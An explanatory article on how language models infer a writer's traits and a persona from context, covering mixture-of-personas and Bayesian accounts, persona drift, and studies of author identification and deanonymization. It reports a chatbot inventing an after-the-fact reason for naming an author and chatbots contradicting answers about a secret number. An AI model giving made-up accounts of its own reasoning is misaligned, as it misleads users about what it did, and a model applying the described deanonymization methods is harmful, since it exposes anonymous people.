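# How language models infer tone, role and character from context, and what this means for consistent personas

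## What do language models infer from context, and what is a consistent character?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. The text the model receives at each step is its context. In a chat, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, all in one sequence.

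Many of the properties that shape a text are latent variables, meaning the text doesn't state them. A review depends on whether the buyer was pleased, and a letter on how old the writer is and how well the writer and recipient know each other. Training rewards a model only for giving high probability to the actual next token, which pushes it to infer these properties without needing labels for them. For example, if a review opens with a late delivery and a crushed box, a model whose internal state represents an annoyed buyer will give more probability to complaints in the next sentence. It will therefore predict better than a model that tracks only grammar and topic.

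To continue a story plausibly, a model also needs some representation of what each character knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that an early form of the AI system Claude completed. In it, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A persona is a character that a model can enact in this way, with traits, a tone and a role.

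The model behind that story was a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by post-training. They give it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) until the Assistant replies the way they want. The Assistant is therefore the default persona of a chat model. An assigned persona, such as a pirate or a patient maths tutor, is one that a developer asks for, usually in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation.

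In a chat, a model has to infer the writer's traits and tone, the role of each speaker, and the persona it should enact next. For example, when a customer writes to a shop's help line for the third time to ask where an order is, the message shows that the writer is impatient, informal and perhaps close to giving up on the shop. It also shows that the writer is a customer and that whoever answers works for the shop. The model's reply should have a very different tone from the customer's. A model can read the anger perfectly and still answer angrily, so a test of how well models read people is, on its own, weak evidence of how well they stay in character.

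### A mixture of possible speakers

The usual way to write the idea down is as a weighted average:

p(next text | context) = Σ p(next text | persona) × p(persona | context)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of a continuation given everything in the context. The Σ on the right-hand side adds up one term for each persona the model could enact. In each term, p(next text | persona) is the probability that the persona would produce the continuation, and p(persona | context) is the probability that this persona is the one speaking, given the context so far.

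Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* why training should lead to something of this form. Training minimises the average of −log p(actual next text | context), which reduces the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training corpus. Many people wrote that corpus, in many moods and with many aims, so its probabilities are a mixture over speakers. Given enough representative data, the model's probabilities should come close to those of the corpus. The paper's version uses an integral instead of the sum. It also keeps the context in both factors, because the same person answers a joke and a complaint differently.

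The argument is about outputs, so it does not establish that the network stores a list of personas and reweights them. Whether real models update as the formula prescribes is a question for the formal theory and its tests.

To see how the formula works, suppose only three personas are possible: a helpful assistant, a sarcastic friend and a hostile stranger. Their probabilities before any reply, called priors, are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The chance that each would give a curt reply, called its likelihood, is 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6. After one curt reply, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.045, 0.032 and 0.012, which add up to 0.089. Dividing each product by that total gives the updated probabilities, called posteriors, which are about 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. After a second curt reply, the calculation is repeated with these posteriors as the new priors.

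| | Helpful assistant | Sarcastic friend | Hostile stranger | Chance that the next reply is curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| After one curt reply | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| After two curt replies | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Two curt replies are enough to make the friend hypothesis more probable than the assistant hypothesis, which started ahead. The size of each step is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds of friend against assistant start at about −2.4. Each curt reply adds the logarithm of 0.4/0.05, about 2.1, so the second brings the total above zero. An ordinary reply subtracts only about 0.46, so it takes four or five to undo one curt reply. A persona assigned in a system prompt adds another term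 to the same sum. That term may be large, but enough opposing evidence can outweigh it.

The model's weights stay fixed during all of this. A change in behaviour that comes from the context alone is called in-context learning, whether the model learns a task from a few examples or adopts a character.

The calculation is the same whoever wrote the curt reply, and in a chat the model wrote it. The words it samples go into the context and count as evidence about who is speaking when it predicts the next ones. Of 100 conversations that start from these priors, about 9 will open with a curt reply by chance, and in those the next reply is nearly three times as likely to be curt as the first was. In the other 91, the assistant's probability rises to 0.94, and the average over all 100 stays at 0.90. If an ideal predictor samples from its own predicted probabilities, its conversations will vary in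 character but not shift toward any one character on average. If they do shift on average, something else must be the cause, such as the user's words or badly estimated likelihoods.

Kang and colleagues describe the same variation in simulated people. Two runs of a base model given the same few demographic traits may reveal further traits that are incompatible. The researchers don't count this as an error, because a few traits fit many people and each run picks out a different subset of them.

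A model's own words are sometimes bad evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes "delusions", in which a system that learned by imitation mistakes its own actions for information about its task. This happens when the people it learned from knew something that it cannot observe. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) constructs an example with a padlock whose code has 15 bits, of which the model can learn at best the first ten. In an expert's record, each bit entered is evidence about the code, and the model wrongly treats the bits it has guessed as evidence too. Further training on its own attempts reduced the error. An assigned persona seems similar. The developer has already decided who is speaking, so a stray curt reply is an accident of sampling, and a model that updates on it as in the table has drawn the wrong conclusion.

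It is unclear whether reading context better makes a model's character more or less consistent. Sharper likelihoods mean larger updates to the model's estimate of which character it is playing, so a model that detects fainter cues might change persona sooner. But a model that reads context better should also get more out of the system prompt, which is context too, and should recognise that an angry message is evidence about the user and hardly any about the Assistant. The natural test is to compare models of different scale (number of parameters, or weights), but the effect of scale is hard to isolate because larger models often belong to a newer generation and have had different post-training.

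The priors in the example may also give the rivals more probability than a modern chatbot's priors would. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of the mixture largely independent of context, and Marks and colleagues base their persona selection model on the idea that post-training refines one character, the Assistant.

### Agents, simulators and role play

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave an early and unusually concrete version of this account. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas then trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, most of the articles the network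 produced were consistent with one set of beliefs: 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and the remaining 36% fitted only the third.

Andreas used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Halfway through an article, the probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, and the network then produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The second result matters more because it shows that the network uses the information, while the probe shows only that the information is present. Activation steering, now a common technique, works on the same principle by adding a direction to the activations of a running model.

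Models trained on real text can also represent properties of the writer, at least simple ones. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues on a network that had learned to predict Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. It matched the star ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen them, and forcing it high or low changed the mood of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs and aims. He adds that a model starts with no particular speaker, and that the speaker takes shape token by token as the text grows.

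In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds adopted both terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that one simulator can produce both a kind character and a cruel one, and that neither is its true self. They compared a chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because the model has no part written in advance. The opening prompt describes the character only briefly, and the rest of the conversation can add to that description or replace it.

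Shanahan and colleagues' best-known illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. On their account, the chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object. Each answer narrows the set of possible objects, and when the user gives up, the chatbot names one that remains. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer. Shanahan and colleagues hold that personas work the same way, with a set of characters still possible and no commitment to any one of them.

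*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, committed to a secret choice once it was written in their context. Each model had to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". When a later question asked for the choice, the answers spread over all ten options. If the context explicitly stated a secret choice, that choice received about 99.9% of the answer probability. Shkolnikov also let the models sample a choice and left it in the history, and they then kept to it in about 99% of cases.

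Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that no increase in scale removes this limit for a chatbot that works only from the visible conversation. If two secret words both fit the conversation so far, some guess would require a different reply for each, and the chatbot cannot determine which reply is right. A private memory solves the problem. Some newer systems keep hidden reasoning between turns, which can serve as such a memory if the model writes the secret there.

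The failure is still easy to find in a consumer product. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag (*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, 2026) had ChatGPT Voice choose a five-digit number and score guesses at it. It contradicted its own answers in all five games, first doing so between turns 4 and 7. In their simulations, a host that never picks a number but always answers consistently with its earlier answers produces games indistinguishable from an honest host's, and both last 5.92 guesses on average. A host that answers consistently on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games. A chatbot could therefore look perfectly consistent with no fixed character behind its answers, and small lapses add up over a conversation.

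### Three kinds of consistency

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers have used "consistency" to mean logical coherence, sticking to a persona, memory and stable values. Three meanings matter for judging whether a model stays in character, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A character is consistent under repetition if it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested simulated people with a method borrowed from police interrogation. They asked for basic facts such as year of birth and number of children, followed up with 40 linked questions, and then repeated the first questions. They also checked whether the answers contradicted each other or real-world facts. None of the eight groups of simulated people matched 63 real people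 on the combined score. They did not score tone, because people speak differently in different settings.

A persona is consistent across tasks if it shows through in different kinds of work. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned personas to five models and had them fill in surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat. They measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 when every response shows the same trait and 1 when the responses split evenly. For Llama-3.3 70B, it was 0.07 for happy and sad personas and 0.40 for political ones. Part of that gap comes from neutral replies, which the measure counts as inconsistent even though many everyday questions give a socialist or a libertarian no occasion to express their politics.

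A persona is consistent over a long conversation if it is the same at the end as at the beginning. A gradual move away from it is called persona drift. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) shows that a persona can be reproduced reliably across repeated runs and still drift within a conversation. The study had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Across repeated runs, the assigned level accounted for 92% of the variation in how the characters scored themselves on a symptom questionnaire, and the wording of the prompt for under 1%. These self-ratings barely changed over conversations of 18 turns. But when other models rated the conversations without seeing the instructions, their ratings of the strongest personas fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18, so the characters still described themselves correctly after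 they had partly stopped behaving that way.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, adds that a persona can be perfectly stable and still represent people poorly. A consistent character also doesn't have to sound the same throughout. For example, a gentle tutor can become brisk when a pupil is about to miss a deadline and still be the same character. In terms of the formula, p(persona | context) should stay concentrated on one persona while its words change with the occasion.

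## Is this inference Bayesian?

The mixture formula is Bayesian when its weights follow Bayes' rule, the calculation used for the three-persona table. Researchers first proposed that language models do something like this as an explanation for how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

### A hidden concept behind each document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalized the idea, starting from an observation about GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". This is puzzling because nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and ordinary documents rarely string together unrelated facts like this.

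They answer that every training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as the way a Wikipedia biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. In the formal model, each document starts with a concept drawn from a prior. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the document by moving at random between unseen states and emitting a token from each. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the opening lines. It can do the same with a prompt whose examples share a concept, and its prediction then follows the mixture formula, with concepts in place of personas.

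The proof compares the true concept θ\* with each rival θ. After n examples, the prompt's likelihood under θ divided by its likelihood under θ\* is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. This is the same log-odds sum as before, except that the evidence comes from examples instead of curt replies.

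The difficulty lies in the joins between examples. In a biography, "German" almost never leads to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join can count as evidence against the true concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the true concept still wins if, for every rival,

Σ KLⱼ(θ\* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The left-hand side adds up how far the rival's predictions are from the true ones at each token of one example. The right-hand side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of an example and from the delimiter between examples. When the condition holds, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add only to the left-hand side.

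The theorem depends on several assumptions. The true concept must be one of those behind the training data, the separator must not be strong evidence for a different concept, and examples must begin roughly as text does after a separator in training. Most importantly, the theorem assumes the model has learned the training distribution exactly, so experiments are needed to find out how close a trained network comes to this ideal.

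Xie and colleagues therefore built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Transformers trained on a single concept or on random token transitions gained nothing from examples, so the mixture of concepts seems to matter, not just variety in the text. A transformer also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five, a case the theorem does not cover.

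Two GINC results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10–40%, although the examples were independent and their order gave no information about the concept. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM predicted ordinary GINC text about equally well, but the transformer got 81% of the prompted answers right and the LSTM got 96%. Prompts are unusual text, so a model can predict its training distribution well and still infer badly from a prompt.

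### The weights inside a small network

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the weights of the mixture inside the network. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences whose hidden variable they controlled. In the simplest experiment, a computer picked one of three biased dice and rolled it repeatedly, and the network predicted each roll without being told which die it was. Two other experiments used linear regression problems and Markov chains, sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one.

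With dice, we can calculate the exact posterior. Suppose someone picks one of three dice at random and rolls it twice. The first die lands on six half the time, and the other two each land on six a tenth of the time. If the first roll is a six, the probability that the first die was picked rises from one third to 0.71. A second six raises it to 0.93.

At each position in the sequence, each layer of the network produces a hidden state, which in the dice network is a list of 128 numbers. Yan and colleagues define a die's task vector as the average hidden state after a long run of its rolls, minus the average across all the dice:

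θₖ = lim (t → ∞) of ( E[hₜ | task k] − μₜ )

Here hₜ is the hidden state at position t, and μₜ is its average over all tasks. The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle. If the network keeps a running estimate of which die it is seeing, its hidden state should start near the centre of the triangle and move towards one corner as the rolls accumulate. In between, it should be a mix of the corners:

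hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₜ,ₖ θₖ + ν(current token)

The weights β are never negative and add up to one, and ν is the contribution of the current token. This equation fitted the hidden states closely at most layers and positions. It fitted worst in the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, where it explained 60% and 52% of the variation.

A network could fit well and still reach the right corner too quickly or too slowly to be Bayesian, so Yan and colleagues compared β with the exact posterior. The two stayed close in all three experiments as the context grew. To test whether the network uses these weights, they replaced the task part of the hidden state with a random mix of the corners and checked whether the output matched that mix. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. This steering failed when they assigned the corners to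 the wrong tasks.

This is strong evidence that a transformer can carry out something close to Bayesian inference internally, not just produce outputs that resemble it. But choosing among three dice is a much smaller problem than choosing among all the kinds of speaker in a web-scale corpus.

### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

A network that can only mix the dice it was trained on will predict a new die poorly, because it will use whichever of those dice, or blend of them, fits best. It would do better to predict from how often each face has come up. To see when networks learn to do this, Yan and colleagues trained them on three common tasks plus a varying number of rare ones that together made up a tenth of the data. When there were few rare tasks, the networks treated every sequence as one of the training tasks. When there were many, they came to rely on statistics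 of the context and predicted unfamiliar tasks better.

The cause appears to be the small amount of data for each rare task, not limited network capacity. When the researchers kept the amount of data per rare task fixed, the change disappeared over the range they could test.

The two abilities depend on separate parts of the hidden state, which lie nearly at right angles. Yan and colleagues suppressed each part in turn and measured how much of the benefit from context the network lost. A figure above 100% means the network predicted worse than it would have without context.

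| Experiment | Task-vector part suppressed: familiar tasks | Task-vector part suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Other part suppressed: familiar tasks | Other part suppressed: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions cost only 2–3%, so the split isn't just a result of damaging the network.

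Learning a new task can be Bayesian too. Predicting from counts is roughly what Bayes' rule gives when the prior covers every possible die, not only the dice in the training data. This is consistent with GINC's failure on new concepts, since training on five concepts probably rewarded little beyond recognizing them. The same distinction between recognizing and learning may apply to characters. Training data contains thousands of pirates for a model to recognize, but the model may have to learn a developer's invented character with an odd combination of habits from the conversation. None of these experiments tested that.

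Both abilities rely on a compact summary of the context, such as the counts of each face. Yan and colleagues also tested a case with no such summary, where the hidden task was a string of 20 balanced brackets scattered among random digits. The network learned to predict almost as well as possible, but its hidden state didn't separate into one part for the task and another for recent tokens. When a closing bracket matched one opened much earlier, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation, while the full bracket history explained about 97%. This network has no task vectors as defined above. A network can therefore predict nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian without the triangle inside it.

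Conversations also contain long-range structure, such as a promise that matters thirty turns later. The triangle still appeared in Markov chains that looked back up to ten tokens, but it is not yet known which natural texts allow a compact summary.

### From dice to personas

Yan and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as translating from English to French or giving an antonym. With more examples, the hidden states in the middle layers moved towards the triangle's corner for the right task. For task variants that changed the word or the answer in an unnatural way, the hidden states stayed mostly outside the triangle's plane. Gemma-3-4B was a partial exception.

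In the persona test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained open model, received up to 128 first-person statements by one of three characters, followed by a cue for another statement. With no statements, each character had a weight of one third. With 128, the right character had a weight of 0.95 and the other two had weights near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

This is roughly what Bayesian inference about a persona should look like, but no one can check the numbers because, unlike with the dice, nobody knows how probable a given sentence is for a given character. An exact posterior might reach 0.95 after three statements or after three hundred, depending on how distinctive they are. Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. They also haven't yet steered a pretrained model along its persona vectors, so it isn't clear that these weights affect which words the model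 produces.

### The martingale objection

One test for Bayesian inference doesn't require knowing the true posterior. It relies on the property that kept the helpful assistant's average probability at 0.90 in the three-persona example. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because anyone who expected that should have changed it already. The probability they assign to a hypothesis is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its current value.

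Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test of language models. They write the property as

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁…Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁…Zₙ)

Given the same n observations, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for the observation k steps ahead. To compute the second forecast, the researcher has the model generate the observations in between and averages over many runs.

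Falck and colleagues give the example of a company testing a headache drug on 100 patients. The company has results for 50 and uses a model to generate the rest. The generated results contain no new information about the drug. If generating them shifts the model's forecasts on average, the model has learned from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

The property must hold if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions for exchangeable data are equivalent to Bayesian inference about some hidden variable. A model that violates the property on such data therefore isn't doing exact Bayesian inference, but satisfying the property isn't enough to show that a model is.

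Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 outcomes of a coin-like process and generated more. The researchers compared any average shift with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure. When the models generated 25 outcomes, most stayed within the range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, more fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

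This verdict on exact Bayesian inference is hard to dispute, but long runs are a severe test for any approximation. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong at least once in 100 steps about 63% of the time. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and kept most runs short. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the GPT-3 base model on the coin data.

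Conversations aren't exchangeable either. Greetings come early and goodbyes late, so the forecast for the next message should change from turn to turn. But under Bayes' rule, the probability of each persona should stay the same on average while a model talks to itself. The relevant test for personas would check this, but it requires a way to measure those probabilities.

### How large are the departures?

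Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models aren't exact Bayesians and measure how much worse their predictions are. They score each forecast by −log p(actual outcome), where lower is better, and subtract the score of an exact Bayesian. After 256 random zeros and ones, the difference was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. For comparison, the best forecast of an unpredictable coin flip scores a full bit. The order of the input can matter more in realistic tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered factual questions from passages of evidence, averaging its predictions over different orders of the passages lowered its score by about 0.15 bits per token.

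They also checked whether a simpler rule would explain the model's forecasts equally well. One such rule predicts each symbol at the frequency seen so far, so it gives zero probability to symbols that haven't yet appeared. With four possible symbols and one example, Qwen2.5-7B was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to this one. After 256 examples the two forecasts were practically the same, so large samples can't distinguish them. But a rule that adds one to every count before computing the frequencies matched the model about as well as their chosen Bayesian forecast. That rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so on data this simple, calling the model Bayesian may mean little more than that it counts symbols and adds one to each count.

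The sensitivity to order plausibly comes from positional encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each token. Chlon and colleagues trained small networks without it, and these gave the same forecast for every order of the examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example made the forecasts 21 times less variable across orders. The same change ruined performance on a task in which the first example had a special role. A chatbot also needs positional information to identify who spoke last.

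Other coin-flip experiments found larger errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model how often the coin landed on heads made little difference, and the model still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing it a series of flips corrected its estimates much more effectively.

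Gupta and colleagues then showed models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian counting adapted too slowly to match the models. A version that discounts older flips did better. Before each new flip, it multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The best γ for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, equivalent to a memory of about eight flips, since the total weight of all past flips approaches 1/(1 − γ). For the post-trained version it was 0.47, or about two flips. That is a very short memory, although they describe the discount as slight. Post-training doesn't always shorten the memory. Mistral 7B's grew from about three flips to eleven.

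Forgetting earlier evidence is good Bayesian practice if the hidden variable can change, as this coin did. Speakers also change in novels and chat logs, so a model may have learned to expect such changes. But an assigned persona is supposed to last, so forgetting earlier evidence about it would be a mistake.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models one coin flip per turn. Their forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Some models, mostly smaller ones, stayed too close to 50%, and others moved too far towards certainty. In a second task, the models inferred a film viewer's type from past ratings and then predicted another rating. Better inference of the type didn't reliably lead to better predictions. In terms of the mixture formula, a model can weight the personas well and still predict poorly what each would say.

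Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to a setting closer to normal use. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. On average, its answer probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the shift.

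A settled belief can still be wrong. On a test of common sense, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers took its answer from a long series without those extra samples. With five extra samples, accuracy returned to 78%. The martingale test can't detect this kind of error, and a model that ignored all evidence and never changed its forecast would pass it perfectly. The martingale property is more useful for finding specific faults. *Martingale Score* (2025), for example, measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes during reasoning, as a sign that the model is entrenching its first opinion.

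### What "Bayesian" can safely mean

"Bayesian" is a reasonable description of language models' average behaviour on simple data such as coin flips, if we allow for a skewed prior, some forgetting and updates of the wrong size. Each allowance makes the description easier to satisfy. Almost any series of updates is Bayesian for some choice of prior and likelihood, so the claim is informative only if researchers fix both in advance, which they can do for dice but not yet for personas.

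The claim that the algorithm inside the network is Bayesian has good support in Yan and colleagues' small transformers and much less in chat models. It isn't even settled whether large models average over hypotheses, as the mixture formula says they do. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 whether sequences of heads and tails came from a random process. As a repeating pattern grew longer, the model switched abruptly from confidently calling it random to confidently calling it non-random. They took this as a sign that the model selects the most probable hypothesis and ignores the rest.

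Averaging over hypotheses can also produce a quick switch. If the only alternatives are a fair coin and a fixed pattern, each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, so six or seven flips raise the pattern's probability from 10% to 90%. The intermediate weights in the persona experiment look more like averaging over hypotheses, but sudden switches at different points would also look gradual when the results are averaged over many prompts.

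For personas, Bayes' rule is safest as a qualitative guide. It implies which evidence should count toward a character, and that a strong prior should take more evidence to overturn. Only measurement can show how much a particular sentence moves a particular model.

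## How well do models read a writer's traits and tone?

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a real letter or chat, but writers know their own age, education and mood, so researchers can have a model guess these from a text and count how often it is right. The count means little unless it is compared with the score of a much simpler guesser, and some well-known results look weaker after that comparison.

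An early test, from 2024, used essays that people had posted on the dating site OKCupid in 2012. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time from about 300 words by each person. It did much better on gender, education and ethnicity than guessing based only on how common each group is in the population, but no better on sexuality or on whether the writer was over 30. Age was probably hard to infer because so many users of a dating site are close to 30. The dating essays may have been in the model's training data, but it still got gender right 80% of the time on student essays too recent to have been included.

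Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that language models can infer personal attributes from posts on online forums, and that larger models do it better. A skilled investigator could pick up the same clues, so the main change was that a model can do it at a small fraction of the cost.

### Naming the author

Guessing a writer's name is much harder than guessing their gender, because there are thousands or millions of candidates instead of two. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving chatbots unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, named Piper for every draft in the article. Competing chatbots mostly named other writers.

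| Draft | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

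Piper had memory switched off and used a private mode. A friend got the same answer on another computer, and Piper got it again through the developer API. The column is the least surprising case, since few people write that kind and Piper has published a great many. The progress report and the novel are harder to explain that way.

Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other people in the channel, one of them Piper. Piper concludes that people pick up writing habits from their social circle, so a model can recognize a writer's circle without identifying the writer.

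A reader of the article suggested that the model might name Piper because Piper often asks chatbots in public to guess authors, and few other people do. A model that had learned this would assign Piper a high probability whenever it was asked to guess an author, even before taking the passage into account. Piper's prompt for the film review described the passage as one of a series of tests of how many words the model needs. That cue is in the prompt, so changing computers doesn't remove it. One way to test this explanation is to send the same prompt with essays by dozens of comparable writers and count how often the model answers "Piper". The article's closest equivalent is the friends' messages, and in at least one case the model wrongly named Piper.

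Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Another reader tried Piper's text and kept getting the wrong names, most of which came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own settings. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper's name. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers got his own name when he tried a passage from his 2019 book, though the model may have memorised the book. One blogger counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes had more to do with subject matter than style.

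Asking the model how it identified the writer is no use. Claude justified its guess about the film review by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film. Piper doubts that claim and thinks models make up such reasons afterwards. I think the Piper test is good evidence that a model can sometimes name a prolific writer from a paragraph or two, but it doesn't show how often, which would require counting the wrong names as well.

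Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often an AI agent could identify the person behind an online account. They studied people who had openly linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profile. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each account. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 67% of the 338 users. The agent could decline to answer, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

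In a larger test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' Hacker News accounts, among about 89,000 candidates. It summarized every account, shortlisted the 100 closest to each profile, and had stronger models choose one and rate their confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, which matches lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found it for 0.1%.

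These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence about style, because the system compares summaries, which keep the writer's job and home town but lose most of the wording. The system also matches more people when it has more evidence, much as the log-odds sum would predict. In a test on film fans, Lermen and colleagues split each person's Reddit posts into two sets by forum and matched them using only the film reviews they contained. At 90% precision, meaning nine in ten proposed matches were right, the system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

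The researchers warn that the Hacker News users in their study are easier to identify than most. Someone who links a forum account to a CV is making little effort to stay anonymous.

### Style or subject matter

Piper suspects that the models detect tiny habits of prose. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, looked for traces of such habits inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. They cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into short excerpts, ran each through the model, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token. In the deeper layers, the probe distinguished the two novels with over 90% accuracy when the excerpts were long enough. Another probe identified which of several novels an excerpt came from with 75% accuracy.

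Sarfati and colleagues report that their probe confused two books by the same author more often than books by different authors. A probe could tell books apart by character names rather than style, but different books rarely share characters, so the confusion between books by the same author suggests that the activations carry something about the author.

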